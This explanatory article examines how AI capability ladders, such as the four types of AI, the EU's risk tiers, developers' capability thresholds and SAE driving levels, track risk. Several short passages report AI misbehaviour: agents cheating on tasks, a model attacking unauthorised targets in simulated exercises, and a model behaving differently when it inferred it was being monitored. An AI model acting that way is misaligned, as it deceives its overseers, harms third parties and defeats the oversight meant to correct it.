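# AI capability ladders and risk: the types, levels and tiers used in industry and policy

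## What a capability ladder is and how it could track risk

A capability ladder is an ordered set of classes for AI systems. Companies, standards bodies and lawmakers have drawn up many of them, sorting systems by what they can do, how independently they act or how risky people consider them. Each class, which may be called a type, level, tier or stage, is a rung. A threshold is the line at which a system moves to the next rung or a legal duty begins. Carmakers describe driving automation in levels, the European Union's AI Act has tiers of risk, and several companies that build advanced AI models rate how dangerous those models are.

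One product can be placed on several ladders at once, at levels that are hard to reconcile. HubSpot, a marketing software company, uses OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT as an example of "limited memory" AI, the second of four types in a scheme common in business writing. *Risk levels*, a guide to the EU's tiers from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, puts chatbots under "limited risk". In the system card *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a developer's report on its models' tests, risks and safeguards, OpenAI treats the models that went into ChatGPT on August 6, 2026 as "High capability" both in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

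ChatGPT can be both "limited" and "high", because all three labels can be correct under the rules of their own schemes. But someone who saw only the first two labels would get a very different idea of the product from someone who saw only the third.

### What stands on the rung

Much of the puzzle arises because the schemes sort different things. OpenAI rates a model, the trained network that a company can build into many products. HubSpot's example is a product, an app that people type into. The EU tier applies to a use. Law & More's *Chatbot rules under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that the tier depends on how a business uses its chatbot, not on how sophisticated the underlying model is. A business whose bot answers customers' questions may have to do little more than tell them they are talking to a machine. The same bot becomes high-risk if the business uses it to make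 important decisions about people in an area that the Act lists. Other ladders sort the human's role. A car's driving level describes how much of the work is left to the driver, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean that the car drives better.

Even "the model" can refer to more than one version. In August 2026 OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in service, a July one in its coding tool Codex and an August one in ChatGPT, and it assessed the August version separately. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a rulebook for makers of the most capable general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and go into many products. It generally uses "the model" to cover every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use.

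### Risk and its four parts

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk in a fairly standard way, as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm that arises from developing, deploying or using AI. Some industries set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet estimate an AI model's risk with that sort of confidence, so it helps to break the risk into parts.

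Four things go into it. The first is capability, and above all dangerous capability: an ability that could contribute directly to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Propensity is how likely a system is to use a capability harmfully without anyone asking it to. Exposure is how many people, systems and decisions a deployed system can affect. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or the severity of harm from a given capability. Very roughly:

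expected harm per day = uses per day × chance of serious harm per use × severity of that harm

Exposure gives the first term. Capability, propensity, safeguards and the share of users who intend harm together determine the second. Capability also strongly affects the third, since a system that can barely write a working program is unlikely to help bring down a power grid.

According to Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, large-scale risks from general-purpose models increase with the models' capabilities and reach. The EU's Code of Practice lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of such risk, along with 10 propensities and 13 other factors, including the number of users and how easily an attacker can remove the guardrails.

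The evidence is that the four parts often don't rise and fall together, so measuring one isn't enough. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own tests, gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart in November 2026. Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same week as Neon, cheated in 0.8%.

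Newer models are not reliably better behaved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on an earlier OpenAI model. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model attacked unauthorised targets more often than two of its predecessors did. The testers had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the result concerns the model's propensity to attack and does not establish the risk to the public with the filters on. Safeguards also vary between models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory found many models that combined extensive knowledge of potentially dangerous biology and chemistry with inadequate guardrails. It is therefore hard to infer a model's behaviour or safeguards from its capabilities alone.

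Most company ladders are nonetheless based on capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies capability thresholds as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks, with capability serving as a proxy, or easily measured substitute, for risk, which is hard to measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make a reasonable case for this by comparing three things a regulator or company could measure. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a very imperfect proxy, but people can know it even before training starts. Capability is a better proxy. Estimates of risk itself would be ideal in theory but are too unreliable in practice. They advise first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working out which capabilities would exceed that level, and relying mainly on those capability thresholds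 when making decisions.

As of 2024, companies did not appear to have set clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, so it was uncertain whether their capability thresholds kept risk at a tolerable level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks for risk monitoring because the developer tracked little besides capability levels.

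### Two systems on one ladder

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a ladder sorts systems by capability alone, and two systems stand on it.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Rung | 2 | 4 |
| Uses per day | 200 million | 10,000 |
| Serious harm | once in 50 million uses | once in 100,000 uses |
| Serious harms per day | 4 | 0.1 |

B is 500 times riskier per use, but A does 40 times as much harm because people use it 20,000 times as often. An official who inspected systems from the top rung down would inspect B, which hurts one person every ten days, before A, which hurts four people a day.

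A defender of the ladder has two good replies. First, the table treats every serious harm as equally bad. If a typical harm from B were 40 times as bad as one from A, the two systems would do equal harm, and if it were worse than that, B would be the more dangerous system. Ladders that developers built with mass-casualty weapons in mind depend on this point. Second, exposure can change fast. With the same 200 million daily uses as A, B would cause 2,000 serious harms a day. B's rung is then a useful warning about the harm it would do if widely released, even though it is a poor guide to the harm B does now.

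### What an ordered scale can and cannot carry

A ladder is what statisticians call an ordinal scale. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes four kinds of scale, following the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A nominal scale only puts things in categories, like apples and pears. An ordinal scale puts them in order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as temperature, the differences between values are also meaningful, and on a ratio scale, such as weight, so is "twice as much". Rung 4 on a ladder is therefore above rung 2 but isn't twice rung 2, and the step from 1 to 2 need not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. Rungs also can't be added up to find, for example, how many rung-2 systems carry as much risk as one on rung 4.

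Many risk analysts have long dealt with this problem in risk matrices, which are tables with classes of frequency along one side, classes of severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of these tables and finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

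Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks arguably count as frequent, so the risk rating depends on severity, and the larger leak is rated "high" while the smaller one is rated "medium". But the smaller leak adds up to 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times the loss from the "high" hazard. The comparison of Systems A and B has the same problem.

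Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than chance. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains how. Frequency and severity are scored from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. The matrix counts any score above 0.5 as high and rates a hazard as low risk if both scores are low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk if there is one of each. The problem arises when more severe events are rarer, for example when frequency = 0.75 − severity. A hazard with severity 0.1 then has frequency 0.65 and a risk of 0.065, and the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with severity 0.375 has frequency 0.375 and a risk of about 0.14, more than twice as much, but the matrix rates it low.

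Under these assumptions, every medium hazard has a risk below 0.125, and every low hazard has a risk of at least 0.125. Anyone who uses the matrix to pick the riskier of a medium hazard and a low one will therefore be wrong every time, whereas picking at random would be right half the time.

Vatanpour and her colleagues tested a risk matrix on real Canadian data, rather than a constructed case, for twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox had warned about, but the matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order. The reversal appeared only after the researchers added four artificial data points from a curve they had fitted to the real ones. The loss of detail did appear in the real data, where risks inside the "low" class differed by a factor of a thousand. The researchers concluded that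 people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not let them drive decisions. That seems about right if people fill in the matrix competently, but a review in JPT, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' journal, found that most of the papers it covered coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

A ladder is cruder than a matrix because it has one dimension instead of two, and Cox's figures do not carry over to it. But his condition suggests checking whether the parts of risk that a ladder leaves out rise or fall with the part it measures. If developers keep their most capable models for a few vetted customers and surround them with safeguards, exposure falls as capability rises, and the rungs may list the systems in the wrong order of actual harm. Vatanpour and her colleagues expect negative correlations in many fields for a related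 reason, which is that risk managers have already worked hardest on the worst hazards. If a ladder's upper rungs trigger strong safeguards and those safeguards work, the ladder could become a worse ranking of the risk that remains. ChatGPT in August 2026 is the opposite case, because models on a high rung go straight to a mass audience. Capability and exposure rise together in that case, so the rung deserves more attention.

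### Five questions for any ladder

How far a particular ladder tracks risk therefore depends on its details, and five questions bring most of them out.

1. What do its makers sort: a model, a product, a use or a human's role?
2. By what criterion do they sort it? The name of a ladder is a poor guide here. The EU's tiers are called risk categories, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out that lawmakers did not define their boundaries by likelihood and severity of harm.
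3. Does a higher rung mean more danger, and if so, danger per use, in total, or only if safeguards fail?
4. Who assigns the rung, and can anyone else check it? A fair test, from *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, is whether several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer.
5. What follows from the rung? Nothing at all follows from "limited memory". "Limited risk" brings a duty to be open with users, and "High capability" commits OpenAI to safeguards.

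### How a rung can mislead

Miscategorisation here means placing a system on a rung that gives a wrong idea of its risk. It can happen even when everyone has followed the scheme's rules exactly, and it takes five forms.

The most obvious error is a rating that is too low. Testing can't easily rule this out, because a test shows only what a model did under one set of conditions. OpenAI acknowledges in its August system card that its evaluations give only a lower bound on capability, and that other prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more. A rating can also be too high, like the one for the ten-pound fuel spill. This does harm too, because money and attention then go to the smaller problem.

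A ladder that records only what models can do leaves out dangers that come from what they tend to do. One example is the unauthorised attacks that the AI Security Institute saw a model make in its simulations.

A rung can also go out of date. HubSpot's page still describes ChatGPT's "limited memory" as a limit of 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), which ChatGPT's models exceeded long ago. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers expect developers to keep revising their thresholds too, partly because AI is advancing quickly and partly because society adapts to it, so the same capability may call for different precautions a few years later.

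Finally, people can classify the wrong thing. The rule that chatbots are "limited risk" does not cover a chatbot that decides who gets a bank loan, because the Bundesnetzagentur counts systems that decide on credit as high-risk. Conversely, a shop's chatbot may belong in the "limited risk" tier even though it runs on a model that OpenAI treats as able to give a novice meaningful help towards making a biological weapon.

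## The four types of AI: reactive, limited memory, theory of mind, self-aware

The four-type ladder sorts whole AI systems by what they can keep track of. Its rungs, in order, are reactive machines, limited memory, theory of mind and self-awareness. HubSpot labels ChatGPT "limited memory", the second rung. No rung has an agreed test, but this ladder is the first classification many people find when they look up the kinds of AI.

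### Where the types come from

The types come from Arend Hintze's *The four types of AI* (2016), a short article for The Conversation, where academics write for the general public. Hintze, who was then studying the evolution of natural and artificial intelligence at Michigan State University, was responding to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report published the month before by the National Science and Technology Council. The officials who signed its covering letter thought it very unlikely that machines would match the breadth of human intelligence within 20 years. Hintze did not dispute this, but he objected that the report dealt almost entirely with machine learning and deep learning, which he called "the boring kind of AI", and gave half a sentence to his own field, which uses simulated evolution to develop AI systems.

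He thought the mainstream methods lacked representation, an internal picture that a machine can consult. He used the four types to describe this gap, and they differ in what the picture includes.

| Type | What the system represents | Hintze's example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Reactive machines | Little or nothing beyond the present situation | Deep Blue |
| II. Limited memory | The world, including the recent past | Self-driving cars |
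| III. Theory of mind | Other agents' thoughts and feelings | None yet |
| IV. Self-awareness | Itself | None yet |

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is reactive, the lowest of the four types. It chose each move from the current position and ignored everything that had happened before, except where one chess rule about repetition required it. A self-driving car is an example of the second type, limited memory. It has to observe nearby vehicles over time to work out their speed and direction, and it adds these observations to a built-in representation of lane markings and traffic lights. It soon discards the observations and doesn't build up experience from them over the years as a human driver does.

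Hintze wrote that one might stop at this point and call it "the important divide between the machines we have and the machines we will build", but he went on to be more specific about what future machines would need. Type III machines would understand that people have thoughts, feelings and expectations, and would adjust their behaviour accordingly. Type IV machines would be conscious, and he thought they were probably far off.

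Hintze does not use harm to define the four types. His only remark about safety is that reactive machines always respond to the same situation in the same way, which is desirable in a self-driving car.

### How the scheme spread and changed

The World Economic Forum republished the article that November, as did the robotics site Robohub, under the title *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016). The radio station Michigan Public interviewed Hintze about it in *MSU researcher looks to biological evolution for clues to improve artificial intelligence* (2017). By July 2021 the business writer Bernard Marr was writing that most people outside technology circles don't realise the "four distinct types" exist. Fox News has also explained the types, and GCFGlobal's online course *The AI Revolution* has a lesson on them. In scholarly writing, *Exploring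 the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Smart Healthcare* uses them as one of its two main frameworks for assessing medical AI.

Later accounts of the four types often omit Hintze's name. Coursera's *4 Types of AI* credits him, but TechTarget's *The different types of AI explained* attributes the scheme only to "experts". These accounts more consistently keep his division between AI that exists and AI that does not exist yet. Coursera and TechTarget both place the upper two types in the second group, and Google Cloud's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, which lists only the first three types, also places theory of mind there.

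The definitions changed more than the names. Hintze used "limited memory" to mean that a system briefly holds observations while it works. Lenovo's *Understanding the 4 Types of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds a second meaning, "training-time memory", which covers systems that learned from historical data. That would include nearly all of machine learning, even AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, which Hintze had discussed alongside Deep Blue as a reactive machine.

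The level of capability expected of "theory of mind" AI has risen. Hintze described it as understanding other agents. Google Cloud's definition also requires decision-making equal to a human's. UNLV's *What is AI?*, a university IT department's page adapted from IBM, pairs theory of mind with "General AI" and self-awareness with "Super AI". This pairing treats a fairly specific social skill as a stage on the way to superintelligence.

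People who use the scheme also disagree about where ordinary products go. Coursera and UNLV both classify Netflix's recommendations as reactive, although Netflix bases them on what a customer has watched. Coursera recommends reactive AI for self-driving cars, and a few paragraphs later gives self-driving cars as its example of limited memory. A scheme that lets one author put the same product in two categories does badly on the test of whether several evaluators would reach the same answer.

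### Official uses are few

The clearest government use of the scheme is the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence Study* (2026), a background memo that legislative staff prepared for lawmakers in July 2026. It opens with the four types, places generative AI and chatbots under limited memory, and describes the upper two as not yet present in real-world systems. Its definition of theory of mind doesn't mention other minds. The footnotes to that part cite a training company and IBM, not Hintze, which suggests that the scheme reached the legislature through teaching material.

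The four types seem to have had little influence there. None of the state AI laws the memo describes sorts systems into them, and the memo's proposed study plan doesn't use them. An analyst presented the memo to the committee on July 15, and North Dakota Legislative Management's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record no discussion of the types.

Official training materials differ on whether to teach the four types. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a syllabus for a computer-skills certificate, the ICDL Foundation expects candidates to describe the "four main categories". The *Artificial Intelligence Curriculum Teacher Handbook for Class XI*, from India's Central Board of Secondary Education, instead divides AI into narrow, broad and general. The four-type scheme has mainly influenced teaching material, and there is little sign of it in rules.

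### Placing a modern agent on the ladder

An AI agent in 2026 is a language model connected to other software. The easiest way to place it among the four types is to add its parts one at a time.

The first part is the trained model alone. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. By Lenovo's account, it is both reactive, because reactive systems may use trained models with fixed parameters, and limited memory, because it learned from past data. Hintze's original wording points to reactive, the lower of the two types.

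The context window is the text that the model can take into account at once. It is limited memory in Hintze's sense, because it holds the conversation so far, much as the self-driving car keeps track of the recent movements of nearby cars.

Many agents also store notes in a file or database and look them up days later. Hintze's cars could not do this, and he treated machines that remember their experiences as something researchers had yet to work out how to build. These agents exceed the description of Type II but don't meet that of Type III, which requires understanding other people, and the ladder has no level between the two.

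The last addition is tools, which may let an agent run programs, browse the web or send email. This is probably the most important addition for risk, because it lets a model act as well as produce text, but the ladder doesn't account for it. A model that can only chat is on the same rung as the same model with the password to a company's servers. Google Cloud's guide lists the four types and also describes agents that plan and act towards a goal, but it doesn't say which type those agents are.

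In practice, nearly all AI systems are classed as limited memory. The paper *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* puts virtual assistants, chatbots and self-driving vehicles in this category. A 2016 car that kept its lane by tracking the traffic around it therefore belongs to the same type as Anthropic's Mythos, a model that, according to the North Dakota memo, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Both qualify because past information affects their present decisions, regardless of how much information they use or what they can do with it. "Limited" describes how long a system retains information, and every real memory is limited in that way, but a reader can easily take the word to mean limited ability.

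### Testing language models for theory of mind

Whether any AI system has theory of mind, the third type, is partly an empirical question. Psychologists usually test for it in children with a false-belief story. In a typical version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "the box" is reporting where the marble is rather than where Sally believes it is.

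In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave eleven language models 40 specially written false-belief tasks. Each task had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three close variants in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model earned credit only if it got all eight right, which would happen by coin toss about once in 256 tries. Older models solved no tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, which was about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recounts that nobody had trained the models for such tests, so the ability looked like a by-product of learning language.

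Tomer Ullman was sceptical of the early results. In *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to Theory-of-Mind tasks* (2023), he tested GPT-3.5 on a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that a character who saw only the label would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the model still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually go. The true-belief variants in Kosinski's tasks partly guard against this error, because a model that always gives the false-belief answer fails them.

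*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on several kinds of test. GPT-4 matched or beat the people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did poorly at recognising a faux pas. Meta's LLaMA2 beat the people on faux pas, but follow-up tests suggested that it did so only because it tended to answer that the speaker hadn't known something, which was the correct answer in the original stories.

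Researchers have since made the stories harder. ExploreToM, which Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a program to search for belief-tracking stories that models get wrong. The survey reports that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on them. Those models are now old, and although the failures are real, a test built by searching for them will exaggerate how often a model fails in ordinary conversation. The survey also describes a role-playing test in which models put their thoughts into words before each line of dialogue. Even strong models did worse than people, particularly when someone held a false belief.

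Answering questions about a story is also different from dealing with someone. In *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* (2025), Moore and colleagues had people and OpenAI's o1-preview try to persuade another party whose beliefs and wishes they first had to discover. The people did 11% better. When the researchers supplied the other party's preferences at the start, o1-preview did better than the people, so its weakness seems to have been finding out what the other party wanted rather than planning. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) assesses whether models can bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting.

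These tests show whether a model can work out what someone believes when tested in a given format, and whether that skill carries over to other formats. They can't show that a model feels anything or understands people the way people understand each other. Hintze's definition requires a representation of other minds and behaviour that adjusts to it. Language models have had a patchy version of the first since about 2023, and the evidence for the second is weaker, so "does not exist yet" is too strong a description of theory of mind AI.

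TechTarget answers that a machine may detect emotions and write long essays while understanding nothing. That may be so, but if no test result could count against this claim, theory of mind is no longer a capability that anyone could observe in a system. Lenovo concedes that it is hard to measure with standard tests. MINE's *Theme Briefing*, written for the mining industry, says that some systems may fall between types, since it is unclear whether a fully autonomous vehicle needs theory of mind to anticipate other drivers.

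### Does danger begin at the upper types?

Hintze never suggested that danger rises from one type to the next. That idea comes from presenting his types alongside the scale that runs from narrow AI to general AI and superintelligence. Google Cloud associates today's "narrow" AI with biased decisions and scams, and only general AI and superintelligence with limitless destruction and human extinction. It also describes superintelligence as self-aware. When teaching material lines up the two schemes, as UNLV's does, a reader can reasonably conclude that the serious dangers come only with levels of AI that nobody has reached.

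The North Dakota memo is good evidence against that conclusion. Lawmakers had asked for a study of AI "exceeding human control", and the memo devotes several pages to the subject. According to the memo, no existing system belongs to the upper two types, so every system in those pages must belong to the lower two. Those systems include Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline in June 2026 after the federal government restricted foreign access to them on national security grounds. Finding a flaw in a program requires a good representation of the program, but not theory of mind or consciousness.

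Simpler systems can also do damage. Lenovo lists scoring among the common uses of reactive machines, and a reactive program that scores loan applications could treat many people unfairly even though it stores no data about past applicants.

The abilities associated with the upper two types still matter for risk, mostly through propensity. A system that models people's beliefs well should be better at deceiving them, and one that can tell when it is being observed can behave well only at those times. The memo describes a 2024 experiment by Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a language model behaved differently depending on whether it inferred that someone was monitoring it. To do this, a model needs some representation of other agents and of its own situation, whether or not it is conscious. These abilities have been arriving piecemeal in systems that the teaching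 pages classify as limited memory, so a reader who waits for an announcement of theory of mind AI will miss them.

The scheme's defenders can fairly reply that it was a popular explanation, not a risk rating. Lenovo makes the best case for it, calling the types educational constructs and denying that they form a maturity model. On this view, the types give beginners a shared vocabulary and help a project team respond when someone calls a chatbot "sentient". This defence works for Hintze, who was arguing about research priorities in 2016 and whose examples fitted his definitions. It works less well for those who repeat the scheme a decade later as a description of the AI now in use. Even Lenovo introduces the types as stages in the evolution of AI, then says they are not stages.

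## The SAE levels of driving automation

The six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, sort a car's features by how they divide the driving between a person and a machine. SAE says the levels are not a ranking, although they look like stages, as the four types of AI do. Unlike the four types, they have one official text with careful definitions, which American regulators use to decide what a carmaker must report after a crash. The levels have also become a model for other ladders, including some for software agents and general AI.

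*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines the SAE levels. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the standard in January 2014 and wrote the current version with ISO, the international standards body. SAE took most of the levels from a scheme by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added the top one.

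### How the standard divides the driving

SAE calls the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic the "dynamic driving task". It covers steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other people. Choosing when to leave and where to go is not part of it.

The "fallback" is the response when a feature can't continue, because something has broken or the car is about to leave the conditions the feature can handle. A person performing the fallback can take over the driving or stop the car somewhere reasonably safe. A system performing it has to bring the car to a stable stop, for example on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

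A feature's "operational design domain" is the set of operating conditions it can handle. These may include types of road, speeds, weather, hours of the day or a boundary on a map.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does while in use | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
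| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving in its operating conditions | Stays ready to take over |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving and the fallback in its operating conditions | Rides as a passenger, if aboard |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does all the driving and the fallback wherever a typical driver could manage | Rides as a passenger, if aboard |

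The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the system detects only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to watch for the rest. From level 3 up, the system does all the monitoring and responding while it is in use, and SAE calls it an "automated driving system".

A feature that drives in motorway traffic jams is level 3 if it needs the person in the driver's seat to take over when it can't deal with a situation, such as a crash scene. It would be level 4 if it could always bring the car to a safe stop when nobody responded. If it could do so in most cases but not all, it would still be level 3, because SAE does not allow intermediate levels such as "partial level 4" or level 2.5.

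An SAE level describes the feature in use, not the whole car. One car might offer level 1 cruise control, level 2 highway assistance, a level 3 traffic-jam feature and level 4 valet parking, and its owner can switch them all off and drive at level 0. Partly for this reason, SAE advises against calling vehicles "autonomous" or "self-driving".

### Intended roles, not driving skill

The standard describes levels as "Assigned, Rather than Measured". The manufacturer assigns a feature's level, which reflects what the feature is designed to do and what the manufacturer expects of the person using it. According to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. Poor performance doesn't automatically change it. A feature designed for level 5 stays at level 5 after it meets a road it can't drive on, and a person who falls asleep while using a level 3 feature still has the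 role, under the standard, of being ready to take over.

The level therefore describes who is supposed to do what. Two level 4 systems can differ in driving ability as much as a terrible human driver and an excellent one. SAE states that the standard imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of performance. A critic may correctly call a company's "level 4" feature level 3 if it sometimes needs a remote human to perform the fallback, but SAE considers it a mistake to conclude from this that the feature is unsafe.

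The standard's first guiding principle is to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and according to a note, the roles it assigns are technical rather than legal. A level therefore doesn't determine who is liable for a crash. But one of the standard's stated purposes is to help answer questions of scope in laws and regulations. A legislature can borrow the definition of level 3 and attach its own duties to it.

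SAE also describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", which would make them categories in no particular order. It denies that level 4 is "better" than level 2 or 3, or that the numbers show technical sophistication or the order in which products will arrive. This seems only partly right, because each step from 0 to 5 hands more of the work to the machine, or does so in more conditions. SAE itself refers to "a step-wise progression through the levels" when describing how it adapted the German scheme. It seems fairer to call the levels ordinal for the amount of work handed over and nominal for everything else, including safety.

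Readers rarely get that distinction. Božović's (2026) explainer for the technology site Engadget, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, presents level 5 as the next step for Waymo's driverless taxis and explains why it is so hard to achieve. That is reasonable for level 5, which removes the limits on operating conditions. Below level 5, a higher number does not necessarily mean a system is harder to build. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been level 4 for decades. SAE itself points out that a level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is technically much harder to build.

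Driving automation features differ in both the division of work between driver and system and the operating conditions, which SAE combined into a single set of levels "for simplicity". SAE asks people to state both when they describe a feature at levels 1 to 4, but in practice they usually give only the level number.

### Why risk does not follow the level

A carmaker can make a car considerably safer without changing its SAE level. SAE leaves automatic emergency braking out of the classification because it takes over only for a moment, so a car with this feature may be at level 0, the same level as a car without it.

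At level 2, a more reliable system can lead to more crashes because its drivers pay less attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early level 2 system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles. Its drivers learn to watch it closely and fail to correct only one mistake in 10,000, so they crash once every million miles. An improved version makes a dangerous mistake only every 5,000 miles. Its drivers go months without seeing one, start looking at their phones, and fail to correct one in 100. They now crash once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though the system makes dangerous mistakes one-fiftieth as often.

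If drivers of the improved version missed one mistake in 1,000, however, they would crash only a fifth as often as drivers of the old one. Whether the improvement reduces crashes depends on how quickly attention declines as reliability improves, which the SAE level doesn't measure. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, an April 2026 research brief from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, cites earlier work in which level 2 systems improved safety, but also evidence that some drivers take up other tasks while using them.

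Level 3 solves this problem by letting the person stop supervising, but the person then has to take over in time when needed. SAE expects a level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it alerts the person to take over. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, during which someone who was reading has to look up, work out what is happening and take the wheel. The person is also supposed to notice some obvious faults without an alert, such as a broken suspension. If nobody responds, the car may have a backup that stops it in its lane, but SAE does not require one for level 3. What happens when a driver has dozed off could therefore differ greatly between level 3 features.

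At level 4, the handover and the driver's attention are no longer safety problems, so risk depends almost entirely on how well the system drives and where. The AAA Foundation mentions robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses and through active police scenes. A shuttle on an enclosed track has few opportunities to do either. Moving from level 3 to level 4 could greatly reduce risk if the system drives well, but it also removes the person who might have caught the system's mistakes.

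Crash counts can't yet show which level is safest. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, collects crash reports by type of system. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that it has not adjusted the counts for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive. Systems at level 3 and above also tend to record crashes in detail, whereas the maker of a privately owned level 2 car may never learn that it crashed. Differences between the totals would therefore partly reflect how well the vehicles record crashes.

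### What drivers make of the names

A driving automation system's SAE level can mislead drivers, and so can its brand name, even if they don't know the level. Research on the two is easy to mix up, and the evidence on brand names is clearer.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) analyses a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran in 2018. Each driver heard the names of two level 2 systems, chosen at random from five, and was asked which activities would be safe while the system was on. Drivers were most likely to consider every activity in the survey safe when the name was "Autopilot". Responses to the other four names differed less from one another.

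All five systems were level 2, so the level can't explain the result. The name may not fully explain it either, since some people had presumably heard about Tesla's Autopilot and were responding to its reputation. Few of the drivers had used such a system, so the survey measures what people expect from a name rather than how they drive with the system.

*Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues at MIT and Consumer Reports, tested how well people understood the levels. In July 2018, 292 people received either SAE's names and definitions or a plainer set written by the researchers. For each category, they ticked the jobs they would still have to do: brake and accelerate, steer, monitor the environment, and respond in an emergency. They earned a point for each job they correctly ticked or left blank, up to a maximum of four.

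| SAE's name | Plainer name | Which got more accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| No driving automation (0) | Intervention technology | SAE's |
| Driver assistance (1) | Assisted driving | Plainer |
| Partial driving automation (2) | Supervised driving | No clear difference |
| Conditional driving automation (3) | Self-driving test vehicle | Plainer |
| High driving automation (4) | Conditional self-driving | SAE's |
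| Full driving automation (5) | Driverless | No clear difference |

The plainer scheme did better in two comparisons, worse in two and the same in two. One of the better results is doubtful, because a test vehicle with a professional supervisor differs from a level 3 car with an ordinary owner. The overall score was 2.77 out of 4, compared with an average of 2 for random answers. "Conditional self-driving" scored 1.62, which is worse than random. This may be partly because some of the "wrong" answers were defensible, since a car that drives itself only on highways does leave its owner work to do elsewhere.

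The sample was far from typical, since the researchers recruited through MIT websites and the participants' average age was over 60. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that engineers' jargon is the whole problem. Participants understood the ends of the scale best under both schemes. Seppelt and her colleagues suggested replacing the six categories with two, "driving" and "riding", but did not test that idea.

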